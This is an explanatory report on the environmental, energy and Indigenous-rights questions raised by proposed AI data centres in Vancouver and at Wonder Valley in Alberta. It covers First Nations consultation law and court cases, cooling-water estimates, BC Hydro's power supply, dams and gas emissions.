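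The Conservatives took power in the autumn. Their leader, Lorne Doerkson, argued that if DRIPA could have solved the province's problems, the parties would not be in court. "Legislation that forces two parties together does not seem very beneficial," Doerkson said, as quoted in Arsenault's *Apparently, Indigenous Rights Are Too Much for B.C.’s Conservatives* (2026). Arsenault, a blogger who opposes repeal, replied that a law has not failed just because it did not prevent every dispute. On 24 November, Doerkson formally instructed the new cabinet to repeal DRIPA. First Nations leaders warned of widespread legal battles, according to Fraser Valley News Network's *First Nations “Lawyering Up” as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward* (2026).

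The Act remains in force unless the legislature votes to repeal it. Repeal would remove a way for governments to agree in advance on how to make decisions about a mine or a dam, and that could well lead to more of the court cases that Doerkson complained about. The federal law would still apply, and the duty to consult would remain because a province can't repeal part of the Constitution.

### The three nations in Vancouver

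Vancouver stands on the territories of the Musqueam, Squamish and Tsleil-Waututh Nations, who never gave up the land by treaty. In that sense, every building in the city is on Indigenous land, and both data centres would be too.

None of the three nations appears to have taken a public position on either site. They may have given their views to the city privately, or they may have had other priorities. They are also major landowners and developers, and the Squamish Nation began Sen̓áḵw, its large housing development near the Burrard Bridge, with Westbank as its partner. Protesters who object on behalf of Indigenous peoples in Vancouver therefore can't cite a statement by the nations whose land it is, though the nations' silence is not evidence of support.

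Spring Magazine compared the Vancouver plans with Canadian extraction projects that go ahead without "Indigenous consultation". It also warned that redevelopment would displace Indigenous residents from low-rent buildings in Mount Pleasant. The neighbourhood may well face that pressure, but the data centres would not replace any homes, since M3 is an office block and the West Georgia site has a steam plant. Westbank told BetaKit that both projects had been through "extensive public consultation". Public consultation involves notices, comment forms and meetings open to everyone, and does not replace government-to-government talks with First Nations.

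The law probably did not require such talks for the rezoning. B.C.'s Court of Appeal held in 2012, in a case from Salmon Arm, that a municipality does not itself owe the constitutional duty to consult. Vancouver has made a political commitment instead. In 2022 its council adopted a strategy, which the city had written with the three nations, for carrying out the UN Declaration.

BC Hydro is a Crown corporation, so the duty to consult can apply to its decisions. But in 2010 the Supreme Court found that BC Hydro could buy power from an existing dam in northern B.C. without triggering the duty, because the purchase would do no new harm to the First Nations there. Supplying a downtown building from the existing grid looks similar. The duty might apply if demand from data centres led to a new dam. Dams on the Peace River have already caused long disputes over treaty rights.

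The three nations may still comment on M3. Another round of public consultation on the site was approaching in late November, according to *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* (Dellplain, 2026).

### Wonder Valley

A First Nation in Alberta has made detailed objections to an AI data centre and gone to court over them. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build the data centre, called Wonder Valley, about 40 km south of Grande Prairie for $70 billion. Most reports give its size as 7.5 gigawatts, although *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gave nine.

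The site is in Treaty 8 territory, which covers much of northern Alberta. First Nations and the Crown signed the treaty in 1899. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has about 4,000 members, has treaty rights there. Its members hunt, fish, trap and gather near the Smoky River and rely on the river for drinking water. The dispute began over who may take water from the river and how the province made that decision.

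In 2020 and 2021 the province consulted the Nation about transferring up to 7,000 acres of public land to Greenview, a rural municipality, for an industrial park. The Nation says it raised 57 concerns about water. Officials said they would consider these later, when reviewing specific projects' applications to use water.

Greenview then applied for 24 million cubic metres a year from the Smoky River. The province concluded that Greenview had to consult the Nation, but Greenview did not notify or consult the Nation, according to Mach (2026), in *First Nation’s lawsuit challenging license to divert water*. The provincial official in charge of the file told the appeals board that notices had appeared on a government website in 2021 and in a local newspaper in 2022, and that nobody had objected. The province issued a preliminary certificate for the full amount in February 2024, but such a certificate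 does not itself allow anyone to take water.

Later that year Greenview sought a smaller licence, for six million cubic metres a year, to support the site's early development. On 15 November 2024 it asked the province's Aboriginal Consultation Office whether it had to consult anyone. Six days later the office, which expected only "negligible" effects on treaty rights, decided that Greenview did not, and nobody told the Nation.

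In January 2025, a month after O'Leary and the province announced Wonder Valley, Chief Sheldon Sunshine wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier asking whether a licence existed. The minister for Indigenous relations replied on 14 February that nobody had submitted a new application, although Greenview had applied four days earlier. The province granted the licence on 7 April. Two days later, at a meeting with ministers, the Nation asked for the preliminary certificate and received a copy of the new licence.

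The Nation appealed to the Environmental Appeals Board and then went to court. *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) described the three judicial reviews then open. In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a government acted lawfully, not whether the project is a good idea.

| Filed | Where | What the Nation challenges | State in early November 2026 |
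|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Environmental Appeals Board | The six-million-cubic-metre water licence | Dismissed in April 2026 |
| October 2025 | Court of King's Bench | The lack of consultation before the province granted that licence | Hearing due in December 2026 |
| September 2026 | Court | The province's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment | Undecided |
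| October 2026 | Court | Consultation on the project at the "lowest possible level", with 15 working days to respond | Undecided |

The disputed licence is for six million cubic metres. In his report on the Edmonton rally, Appel gave 24 million, the figure in the preliminary certificate.

The appeals board accepted that the Nation's members use the river, but found that the licence did not affect them directly. The licensed amount is about 0.0556 per cent of the river's yearly flow. The pumps would run only from mid-April to mid-November, and the licence requires Greenview to reduce or stop pumping when the river falls too low. The pumps would be 63 km from the Nation's reserves, but only about 6 km from a member's trapline and across the water from a gathering place. The board found no evidence that this pumping would harm the fishing, the trapline or the drinking water.

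The Nation answered that it lacked such evidence because nobody had consulted it. It said that with proper consultation, it would have visited the site, interviewed elders and trappers, and hired experts. Greenview replied that the Nation had had plenty of time to hire experts since filing its appeal. This is a fair point about the appeal, but it does not excuse the earlier failure to consult. The duty to consult is meant to bring out possible harms before a government decides, and the province judged the harm negligible before it heard from the people who use the river.

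The province has the better case on the quantity of water. Even the full 24 million cubic metres would be only about 0.22 per cent of the river's yearly flow. Flow can fall below the average in a dry summer, and Greenview itself declared an agricultural disaster during a drought in July 2025. The licence has rules for low water for this reason.

The Nation has the better case on the process. In 2021 officials put off its questions about water because the land transfer came first. In 2024 the province looked at a small, temporary water licence, which would lapse if the province later granted the full amount, and found that it hardly mattered. The province then exempted the whole project from an environmental assessment, the obvious place to consider the project's water use, heat and other effects together. Together these decisions left the Nation very little chance to discuss the project as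 a whole, though each may look reasonable by itself.

Two other First Nations, Mikisew Cree and Athabasca Chipewyan, have made a similar complaint about Alberta's entire consultation system. They sued in 2020, arguing in part that the province wrongly limits consultation to "site-specific" issues. JFK Law's *Alberta Court of Appeal confirms that systemic challenge to provincial consultation regime* reports that their case can go to trial. If they win, it would be harder for the province to treat a project like Wonder Valley piece by piece.

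In its *Comments on Draft Co-operation Agreement between Alberta and Canada* (2026), Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation also told the federal Impact Assessment Agency that it had "significant questions and concerns" about the agreement and what it would mean for the regulation of industry in its territory.

O'Leary Digital, the company behind Wonder Valley, asked the court to throw out the case about the water licence. It argued that it was the real beneficiary of the licence and that the Nation should have served it with the court papers. As proof, it gave the court a 59-page contract with Greenview in which only five pages were readable. On 13 August 2026, Justice P.K. Johal rejected the request and refused to let the company take part. Johal wrote that the company "cannot withhold basic information and then blame SLCN" for missing a step (quoted in Walker, 2026, *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new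 front*). Greenview said the blacked-out pages were protected commercial information. O'Leary Digital has appealed the ruling.

Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026), a bulletin from a law firm that advises developers, concluded that a company that leaves a municipality to secure its permits also depends on the municipality and the province to consult properly. If they don't, a court can later cancel the permit. So far no judge has cancelled the licence or stopped the project, and O'Leary Digital told Walker that its plans had not changed.

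### First Nations that want mines and data centres

The claim that the profits go elsewhere is often true, but not always. The Tahltan Nation's territory in northwestern B.C. is rich in copper and gold. In 2022 its central government signed an agreement with the province under DRIPA that made Tahltan consent a condition of environmental approval for Eskay Creek, a gold and silver mine. A similar agreement in 2023 covered changes at Red Chris, a copper and gold mine. These agreements let the Tahltan turn down a mine, but they also help a company that wins Tahltan support, because the Tahltan are then less likely to sue. It is unclear what would happen to such agreements if DRIPA were repealed.

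The Piikani Nation and the Stoney Nakoda Nations went to court in support of Grassy Mountain, a coal mine proposed in southwestern Alberta, after regulators rejected it. They challenged the federal government's part in the decision. According to Fasken's *Alberta First Nations Court Challenge Provides a Lifeline for Grassy Mountain Project* (2024), the court found that the federal government had owed them consultation because it had promised it in a news release. In an earlier case, a judge had held that a First Nation's loss of income from an agreement with a mining company could itself trigger the duty to consult. The Grassy Mountain court did not decide whether that was right. If it is, a government may have to consult a First Nation before rejecting a mine as well as before approving one.

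Indigenous ownership most directly addresses the complaint about profits. Awini wrote that Indigenous peoples are the second-largest owners of renewable energy assets in Canada, not counting transmission and distribution, and that many communities see the energy transition as a chance to gain autonomy. Many are also open to working with mining companies, but are wary of environmental damage and of companies that ignore their right to consent.

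The Woodland Cree First Nation, also in Treaty 8 territory, has shown the same mixture of interest and caution towards development. In 2025 it announced plans to develop a data centre with a private partner, but it had also objected to a peat-harvesting project that would drain 233 hectares of wetland in its territory, and the appeals board had allowed it to challenge the approval. More communities will have to decide which projects to support, since companies are proposing AI data centres in B.C. from Terrace, in the northwest, to Kamloops (Watson, 2026, *Welcome or Not?*).

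Even Sturgeon Lake has been open to negotiating. In February 2024 Greenview proposed a memorandum of understanding that it had drafted without the Nation. The Nation rejected it but asked in May for "meaningful discussions" to continue. It had a financial reason to negotiate, because it was still carrying a $19 million deficit from a 2023 wildfire that had destroyed buildings in the community. After the August ruling, Sunshine asked O'Leary and the province for the designs and technical reports so that the Nation could assess them, "like every other project of this scale".

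## How much water would the data centres use?

The Vancouver data centres would take drinking water from the city's mains, whereas the Wonder Valley dispute is over river water. Based on Telus's figures, they would use about 91,000 litres a day, roughly what 370 people use at home. That is a tiny share of the region's supply, but it is a yearly average, so it doesn't show how much they would use on the hottest days, when the region is most likely to run short.

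### Where the heat goes

In an evaporative cooling system, water absorbs heat inside the building and flows to a cooling tower, usually on the roof. There it trickles over a large surface while fans pull air through. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the rest returns to the building cooler. The operator has to replace the water that evaporated. Many operators use mains water because contaminants in river or lake water clog the equipment, according to National Magazine's *Data’s dark, thirsty side*. Evaporating about 1.5 litres of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat, so a fully evaporative data centre running at 100 MW would lose about 150,000 litres an hour.

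Telus planned a closed-loop, direct-to-chip cooling system, according to BetaKit. A metal plate sits on each chip, and liquid runs through narrow channels inside the plate. The warm liquid then flows to a heat exchanger, where its heat passes through thin metal walls into water in a second set of pipes. The cooled liquid returns to the chips. Almost none of it evaporates, because it never touches the air.

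The operator would have to release any heat the district energy networks couldn't take outdoors, through either a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator and uses no water, or a cooling tower, which evaporates water. A data centre with a closed loop around its chips can use either one. *Data Centre Futures*, a report by the engineering firm Arup, describes closed loops as typical of data centre cooling in general, so the term alone is weak evidence that a building uses little water.

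Using less water for cooling can require more electricity. A dry cooler can't bring the cooling liquid below the temperature of the outside air, but evaporation can. On a hot day, an operator that avoids evaporation may have to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of power. In Vancouver the extra electricity use would probably be small, because summers are mild and liquid at 40°C or more can cool the newest AI chips.

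Telus promised to save both water and electricity. In its announcement, Telus said its cooling would use 80 per cent less energy than cooling in traditional data centres. This is plausible, since many older data centres blow chilled air through the servers, which is less efficient than piping liquid to the chips. Daily Hive reported a broader claim from the company, that the buildings would be 80 per cent more energy-efficient than a traditional data centre. That can't be right, because the chips use most of a data centre's electricity.

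### From 90 per cent to 91,000 litres

Telus said that its Vancouver data centres would use 90 per cent less water than traditional ones, saving about 300 million litres a year at full scale. On those figures, traditional data centres would use about 333 million litres a year and Telus's would use about 33 million, or about 91,000 litres a day. The 33 million figure is Phan Nay's inference, and Telus does not seem to have published its own.

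iNFOnews, a news site in the B.C. interior, reported a reduction in water use of "up to 90 per cent". If the true reduction were 80 per cent, the data centres would use about 67 million litres a year, twice as much as with a 90 per cent reduction.

Telus did not explain what it meant by a traditional data centre, but it does not seem to have chosen one with unusually high water use to make its own look better. Removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 1.7 billion litres a year if West Georgia drew 100 MW and M3 drew 26 MW, five times the 333 million that Telus's figures imply for a traditional one. The company may have been thinking of a data centre that evaporates water only in warm weather, or one that rarely runs at full power.

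Metro Vancouver supplied 400 billion litres of water in 2023, according to a report in its *Water Committee Agenda* (2026). The data centres' 33 million litres a year would be less than a hundredth of one per cent of that. The report estimated that each person used 245 litres a day at home, which would make the data centres equal to about 370 people. This is an estimate because most houses in the region have no meter. Metro Vancouver's *Drinking Water Conservation* page gives 270 litres, which would make the data centres equal to about 340 people. The same page says the region uses enough water every day to fill the BC Place stadium, which would take the data centres about 30 years.

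| Water use | Litres a day |
|---|---|
| One person at home | 245 |
| The data centres, averaged over a year | 91,000 |
| Both Vancouver buildings at full power, if they evaporated water to remove all their heat | 4.5 million |
| Leaks, firefighting and other estimated losses across the region | 145 million |
| The whole region, on average | 1.1 billion |
| The whole region in summer | 1.5 billion |

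Telus's figures give little reason to think that the growth of AI is creating a challenge for Vancouver's freshwater security. Lynds (2026) warned of such a challenge for Canada in *Why water is the real bottleneck in Canada's AI boom*, and the warning may be true of drier places, or where data centres rely on evaporation for cooling.

### The protesters' estimates

LaRocque's estimate was far too low. He told Daily Hive that the data centres would use over 1,400 litres a day if each of 60,000 GPUs processed one AI prompt. That is about 23 millilitres a prompt, in line with an estimate Phan Nay cited of up to 500 millilitres for 10 to 50 prompts. But a busy GPU can answer thousands of prompts a day. Telus's own numbers give a total about 65 times as high as LaRocque's.

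Spring Magazine wrote, without giving a source, that one of the data centres would "waste" between 55,000 and 70,000 litres a day. That estimate is about right for West Georgia but several times too high for M3, the smaller building. If water use is proportional to power, West Georgia would use about 72,000 of the 91,000 litres in Telus's total, or about 60,000 if the total also covers Kamloops, which is unclear. M3 would use less than 20,000 in either case.

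What's On Queer BC's call to join the June march, *Say ‘No’ to AI Data Centres in Vancouver*, gave the highest estimate, saying that the data centres would need "millions of liters of water daily". This would be correct for buildings of that size that got rid of all their heat by evaporation, but it is dozens of times too high as a daily average for the system Telus proposed.

The same article argued that closed-loop data centres still evaporate a lot of water in hot, dry weather, and this may be right. Telus's total of 33 million litres would be enough to carry away all the heat from both buildings for about a week. The operator could therefore reach that total by using very little water for most of the year and then millions of litres a day in a heat wave. The "more conventional" system that Creative Energy's president mentioned for extreme scenarios could work this way. Telus gave no seasonal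 breakdown, so it is impossible to tell whether water use would follow this pattern.

### The 2026 water restrictions

Metro Vancouver restricts outdoor water use every year from 1 May to 15 October. It normally begins with Stage 1, which limits lawn watering to one morning a week. In 2026 it began with Stage 2, which bans lawn watering, and people in Vancouver who broke the rules risked a $500 fine, according to the City of Vancouver's *Stage 2 watering restrictions begin May 1* (2026). Stage 3 followed on 8 June, and residents could no longer use sprinklers, top up pools and hot tubs, or wash their cars at home.

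The weather was part of the cause. Melting snow helps keep the region's reservoirs full into the summer, but on 1 May the snowpack was at 44 per cent of its historical average, and by the start of June it was below 15 per cent. Forecasters also expected a hot, dry summer. The reservoirs themselves were at typical levels.

The more immediate problem was that the First Narrows Crossing, a pipe that brings water to Vancouver from reservoirs on the North Shore, had been out of service since the previous October while crews worked on a new tunnel under Stanley Park. Without it, Metro Vancouver had to keep the region's use below 1.4 billion litres a day. Above that level, water pressure could fall and hinder firefighters.

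The region stayed under the limit, though use reached 1.37 billion litres on the worst day, according to Water Canada's *Metro Vancouver set to revert to Stage 2 water restrictions*. The pipe came back into service, and the region returned to Stage 2 on 16 July. The City of Port Coquitlam's *Region Moving From Stage 2 to Stage 1 Water Restrictions* (2026) announced a move to Stage 1 from 1 September, because reservoir levels were within the typical range for the time of year. Only the Stage 1 restrictions, which are the mildest and apply every year, were due to be in force by the October march.

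Neither Vancouver data centre was operating in 2026, so they did not contribute to the shortage, but a similar summer could come after they open. On the worst day of 2026, the region was 30 million litres below its limit. An extra 91,000 litres would have used 0.3 per cent of that margin. If both buildings had removed all their heat by evaporation, they would have used 15 per cent, which is a lot for two buildings, but the region would still have been under its limit.

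### Is it fair?

Chuck Wright, who lives two blocks from M3, told Phan Nay on the June march that he was worried about the data centres' water use during Stage 3 restrictions. Yi-Kieran, the COPE candidate, said that even if Telus's figures were correct, it was "not really fair that something can go and suck up 33 million liters" during a drought.

The data centres' small share of the region's water does not answer this. One family's hot tub uses an even smaller share, and the region still told people not to top theirs up. Restrictions work only if many people each give up an amount that makes no difference by itself. Daily Hive's *How Metro Vancouver is aiming to cut per-person water use* (2026) reported that Metro Vancouver also wants to reduce daily use per person from 384 litres to 320 by 2035. About 1,400 people would have to make that cut to free up enough water for the data centres.

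The water restrictions were meant to treat some uses differently from others, and they mainly limit outdoor uses that people can do without for a few weeks. Under Stage 3, water-efficient commercial car washes could stay open and golf courses could still do some watering. Laundries and breweries also use water indoors as part of their business. A data centre would get much the same treatment, and its operator couldn't stop cooling the computers while they were running.

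But the laundries are already there, and the city has not yet approved the data centres. Yi-Kieran reasonably asks whether Vancouver should add another large user that can keep using water during a drought. Whether people object to this more than to a brewery's water use will probably depend on whether they think AI is useful or harmful. A more practical response would be to ban the data centres from evaporating mains water under Stage 2 restrictions or above. They might then need more electricity on hot days, but the operator would be giving something up along with everyone else.

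### Water used to generate power

All of these figures are for water used at the data centres themselves. World Vision Canada's *Insatiable* distinguishes this from indirect use, which is water used elsewhere to support a data centre. Many gas and coal power stations, for example, need water to cool the steam that drives their turbines, so a data centre that saves water by using more electricity may just move some of the water use to a power station.

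This matters more on the Prairies than in B.C. A Meta executive said in July that the company's one-gigawatt data centre north of Edmonton would use less water in a year than a typical Alberta golf course, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Keeping cool* (2026). But a gas-fired plant will power the data centre, and that plant may need water too. *Data centres may consume far more water than developers are suggesting* (Shomachuk, 2026) points out that Bell's data centre near Regina will eventually need up to 1.2 gigawatts, a quarter of it from a provincial grid whose capacity is mostly fossil-fuelled.

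Telus expected 98 per cent of its electricity to be renewable, and most of B.C.'s power comes from dams. Water that passes through a dam's turbines returns to the river, so generating the power uses up little water, although some evaporates from the reservoir. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of that evaporation the Vancouver data centres would account for. Dams also harm rivers in ways unrelated to water consumption.

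### Recycled water and unchecked figures

Telus planned to use some recycled water from BC Place but did not say how much. The data centre would evaporate just as much water, but less of it would come from the mains. Recycled water and rainwater are exempt from the restrictions, so the operator could use them in a drought without taking drinking water from anyone or lowering the pressure in the pipes. Enough recycled water would largely answer the fairness objection at West Georgia. M3 is across False Creek from the stadium and would probably get none. Telus was also looking into using Vancouver's rainfall, but most of it comes in the cooler months, when the data centres would need it least. Storing enough for August would take large tanks.

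It is not clear whether Telus had already counted the recycled water in its 90 per cent. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that percentage, the 300 million litres or the 80 per cent saving in cooling energy. The city engineers' review of M3 covered the size of the pipes but not the building's annual water use.

The figures may also be out of date, since Telus has left both projects. Jäger (2026) reported in *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver* that Westbank has not named its new partner. That company could choose a different cooling system. If the buildings open, their water use will be easy to measure. LaClaire (2025) noted in *Effective Water Use in the City of Vancouver*, a memo from the city engineer to council, that every type of property in Vancouver except detached houses and duplexes is fully metered. The public would see the readings only if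 the operator released them or the city required it, perhaps as part of the impact assessments the city is planning.

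## Would the data centres need more dams or gas?

Telus's data centres would not need a dam of their own. Running at full power all year, the three B.C. sites would use a combined total of about a quarter of the electricity from Site C, the province's newest large dam. But BC Hydro has imported more power than it exported in each of the past three years, expects demand to grow by a fifth by 2030, and is studying two more large hydro projects. In dry years, some of the extra power would probably come from gas-fired plants outside B.C.

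### From megawatts to gigawatt-hours

A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the electricity used by drawing 1,000 MW for one hour. Drawing 150 MW constantly for a year, or 8,760 hours, would use 1,314 GWh. The two Vancouver buildings would account for 1,104 GWh of this, based on the 126 MW figure that Telus gave Phan Nay.

BC Hydro sold 58,371 GWh in the year to March 2026, according to its *2025/26 Annual Service Plan Report* (2026). About 56,800 GWh of that was domestic sales, to which the data centres would add 2.3 per cent, as much electricity as 139,000 average households use. The Site C dam normally produces about 5,100 GWh a year, according to BC Hydro's *Agriculture Monitoring and Follow-Up Program 2026 Annual Report* (2026). It produced only 3,574 GWh in 2025/26 because it did not reach full operation until August 2025.

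Actual use would be lower than 1,314 GWh, partly because Telus planned to add computers in stages until 2032. Even a full data centre rarely draws its maximum, because the operator has to reserve enough power for moments of peak demand, such as a hot afternoon when every chip is busy. Chips also break down or sit idle, and fewer people use chatbots at night. But GPUs are so expensive that their owners try to keep them busy. If the data centres averaged 70 to 80 per cent of their maximum, which is a reasonable guess, they would use between 920 and 1,050 GWh a year.

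### Drought, imports and new demand

Most of BC Hydro's electricity comes from dams, so its supply depends on rain and snow. Supply can differ by more than 16,000 GWh between the wettest and driest years, or 12 times the most that the data centres could use.

In 2021/22 BC Hydro exported 5,979 GWh more than it imported. Two years later, during a long drought, it imported 13,599 GWh more than it exported. Net imports fell to 8,356 GWh the next year and 4,344 GWh in 2025/26, because more water reached the reservoirs and Site C had opened. The snowpack was still below average in the spring of 2025, but by March 2026 the reservoirs held more energy than their ten-year average.

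Barry Penner, who chairs the Energy Futures Institute, argued that B.C. was not generating enough of its own electricity. Most of the imports came from the United States, and the BOE Report quoted him asking whether anyone could promise that President Trump would not restrict sales. This is a fair worry about dry years, but BC Hydro was a net exporter in 8 of the previous 15 years.

In the longer term, the problem is growing demand, which BC Hydro forecasts will rise 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. It names AI and data centres among the causes, along with electrification and industry. The liquefied natural gas (LNG) industry is a bigger competitor for power than Telus. LNG plants chill gas until it becomes liquid, using compressors that run on either gas or large amounts of electricity. BC Hydro has signed a memorandum with Ksi Lisims LNG, a plant planned for the northern coast,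 on the steps towards supplying it with up to 600 MW, four times what Telus wanted. BC Hydro also plans to double transmission capacity between Prince George and Terrace with the North Coast Transmission Line, partly to serve industry in the northwest, where several mining companies also want power.

To meet this demand, BC Hydro is buying power from private developers. Ten wind and solar projects chosen in 2024 should supply about 4,830 GWh a year. A second group, which the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced in May, should add 3,500 GWh, less than the 5,000 GWh BC Hydro had hoped for. None of the second group will open before 2032. M3 was due to open at the end of 2026, so it would have used power for years before those projects produced any.

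BC Hydro also wants customers to use less electricity. According to its *Powering Growth Plan*, a new conservation programme should save 2,200 GWh a year by 2030. That is more than the data centres would use.

| Electricity | GWh a year |
|---|---|
| M3 at 26 MW | 228 |
| Telus's first 85 MW | 745 |
| All three Telus sites at 150 MW | 1,314 |
| Site E, a possible new dam | 3,000 |
| All the new power B.C. will allocate to data centres by February 2028 (400 MW) | 3,504 |
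| Site C | 5,100 |
| Ksi Lisims LNG at 600 MW | 5,256 |
| BC Hydro's net imports in 2023/24 | 13,599 |
| BC Hydro's sales in 2025/26, without exports | 56,758 |

The figures for the data centres and the LNG plant assume that they run at full power all year.

### Why BC Hydro is studying more dams

Annual totals do not show whether BC Hydro can meet demand on the coldest winter evening, when people use the most electricity. BC Hydro's *Future capacity planning* compares the problem to a highway, which may carry many cars over a year and still jam at rush hour. Wind and solar farms add energy over the year, but at six o'clock on a January evening it is dark and may be windless. A dam with a full reservoir can produce more power whenever its operator opens the gates.

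BC Hydro's hourly demand peaked at 9,945 MW in 2025/26 and at 11,363 MW two years earlier. Telus's 150 MW would add 1.3 to 1.5 per cent to those peaks. Upgrades to existing dams should provide more than 1,000 MW, half of it from a sixth generating unit at Revelstoke. International Water Power's *B.C. revives large hydropower ambitions as electricity demand set to surge* (2026) noted that these upgrades avoid the higher costs and environmental effects of building at new sites. They would provide several times the power Telus needs, but homes, cars, mines and LNG plants will need the same capacity.

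BC Hydro is therefore investigating two new projects. Site E, on the Peace River, could provide up to 750 MW. The Homathko project, which the Homalco Nation proposed in 2025, would have up to four dams about 250 km northwest of Vancouver and could provide up to 900 MW. BC Hydro has not decided to build either one. After the current investigation, each would need two to four years of planning before a final decision.

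At full power, the Telus cluster would use 44 per cent of Site E's annual energy. The province's whole first allocation for data centres would use more than Site E could produce, and almost exactly what the second group of private power projects will supply. The two buildings in Vancouver would not require a dam on their own, but AI as a whole could account for a large part of the case for building one.

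### How the province rations power for AI

BC Hydro used to serve large customers in the order they applied. In January 2026 its chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, told Global News that without a new process "we could easily be overwhelmed" by requests from AI companies and data centres. The province had already banned new connections for cryptocurrency mining. It chose to limit the electricity available to data centres and make companies compete for it.

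The limits took effect on 1 February 2026. Over two years, BC Hydro may offer 300 MW to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones, according to BLG's law firm bulletin *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). AI projects can also have any of the 100 MW that conventional ones leave unused. A data centre counts as AI if at least 10 per cent of its electricity goes to AI work. No project may request more than 145 MW. The annual rate stays the same for the year from February 2028, with limits of 150 MW for AI and 50 MW for conventional data centres.

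Applicants had to put down $25,000 per megawatt requested and be willing to cut their use at 24 hours' notice. They also bid on price, starting at 10 per cent above the standard industrial rate. BC Hydro weighs the bids along with benefits to the economy, the environment and First Nations, and whether the project would keep data under Canadian control. It planned to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September, but the winners do not seem to be public.

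Most of Telus's planned load was exempt from these rules. The Government of British Columbia (2026) let well-advanced projects continue under the old process if they had signed a study agreement or paid a design deposit. Susie Rieder, a BC Hydro spokesperson, told Phan Nay that Telus's initial supply was already secure and that the company would pay standard rates for it. Telus would have to compete only for the other 65 MW, more than a fifth of the 300 MW available to AI.

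Most of that expansion was probably for West Georgia. BC Hydro would not say how it had divided the first 85 MW, but 39 MW for West Georgia, 26 MW for M3 and 20 MW for Kamloops add up to exactly that. If it split the power this way, West Georgia still needed about 61 MW to reach its full size, none of which BC Hydro had promised.

LNG plants, mines and sawmills do not have to compete for electricity. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* justifies the limits partly on the grounds that AI and similar industries bring fewer benefits than electrifying oil and gas, mining and LNG. This complicates the protesters' complaint about fossil fuels, because if the Vancouver data centres never open, BC Hydro could sell the power to an LNG plant instead of using it to reduce imports. Chuck Wright, the Mount Pleasant resident who marched in June, was consistent,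 since he objected to more LNG and more dams as well as to the data centres.

### What Site C did to the Peace River

Site C, now officially the John Horgan Dam, is the third dam on the Peace River, which flows from northeastern B.C. into Alberta. It turned 83 km of the river into a reservoir and flooded about 5,500 hectares of land, including farmland, forest and places where First Nations hunted, fished and gathered plants.

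The dam blocks bull trout and other fish that swim upstream to spawn, so BC Hydro traps some of them below it and trucks them upstream. Bacteria in flooded soil also turn mercury into methylmercury, a toxic form that builds up in fish, where levels can stay high for decades. In 2014 a federal-provincial review panel concluded that the project would significantly harm fish, wildlife, and fishing and hunting by Treaty 8 nations, and that BC Hydro could not fully prevent this harm.

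Most of the change to the Peace River's flow came from the W.A.C. Bennett Dam, which opened in the 1960s and holds back the spring melt so that BC Hydro can release it in winter. Site C reuses that water after it has passed through the turbines at the Bennett and Peace Canyon dams. It produces about 35 per cent as much energy as the Bennett dam with 5 per cent of the reservoir area, according to BC Hydro's *Site C Aboriginal Group Communication Plan* (2026). Site E would also reuse the water, but it would put a fourth dam on a river that First Nations say has already lost too much. A project on the Homathko would disturb a river that has no large dam.

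Two Treaty 8 nations, Prophet River and West Moberly, asked the federal and provincial courts to overturn Site C's approvals. The courts ruled against them, finding that the consultation was adequate and that the governments did not have to decide, before approving the dam, whether it would infringe the treaty. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the nations' appeals.

In 2018 both nations sued over the treaty itself, arguing that the three dams together had breached it. A judge refused to halt construction but wanted the trial finished before BC Hydro flooded the valley. The trial never took place. Prophet River settled in 2020, and West Moberly settled its claim over Site C in 2022 but kept its claim over the older dams. No court has therefore decided whether Site C infringed the treaty.

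Another Treaty 8 nation, Blueberry River, won a broader case in 2021. The B.C. Supreme Court found that the province had breached the treaty by allowing so much industrial development that members could no longer meaningfully exercise their rights. That ruling would probably make another dam on the Peace harder to approve.

Construction of the Site C dam began in 2015, long before Telus planned its data centres, so AI did not cause the damage there. But using a quarter of the dam's electricity for AI leaves less for everything else. The protesters' claim about rivers is strongest when applied to a future dam.

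### Gas inside and outside B.C.

BC Hydro burns very little gas itself. Its thermal power stations produced 149 GWh in 2025/26, or 0.2 per cent of its supply. Telus said that 98 per cent of its power would be renewable, which matches the usual figure for electricity generated in B.C. but leaves out imports. The Deep Dive's *BC Hydro Imports Record Quarter of Province’s Power Amid Prolonged Drought* reported that most imports in 2023/24 came from the United States and Alberta, where fossil fuels generate much of the power.

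The public may also find it harder to follow BC Hydro's progress towards supplying 100 per cent clean electricity by 2030, as it must. *BC Hydro scales back clean electricity reporting* (Waters, 2026) found that the utility had dropped its clean-power results from its annual report and will now publish them only in a separate sustainability report. In August BC Hydro agreed to buy Island Generation, a 275 MW gas-fired plant in Campbell River (Swagath, 2026, *BC Hydro to buy Island Generation facility in British Columbia*). The Northern Beat opinion piece *BC government’s ramped up power plans explore more hydroelectric dams* argued that the province's June energy plan had opened the door to more gas-fired power.

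New demand in Vancouver can raise gas use hundreds of kilometres away, because B.C. shares power lines with Alberta and the western United States. To serve the data centres, BC Hydro would import more power in a dry year and export less in a wet one. Either way, power plants outside B.C. would have to make up the difference, often by burning more gas, since wind and solar farms already produce as much as the weather allows.

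A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied all 1,314 GWh, emissions would be about 525,000 tonnes a year, roughly what more than 100,000 cars emit. Actual emissions would be lower, because BC Hydro can hold water back and import power when California has surplus solar electricity, and because new demand leads to new wind farms over time. But they would still be well above an estimate based on the 98 per cent figure, at least in dry years.

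Alberta's projects are a much more direct source of emissions. The province's grid operator limited new connections for large projects to 1,200 MW until 2028 and has given all of it to two projects, according to BLG. Developers who can't wait have a strong reason to build their own gas plants. Synapse's proposed 1.4-gigawatt plant in Olds would emit nearly five million tonnes a year at full power. Planned data centres across Canada could total 20 gigawatts, more than 130 times the size of Telus's B.C. cluster, according to a government document described in Energeticcity.ca's *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026).

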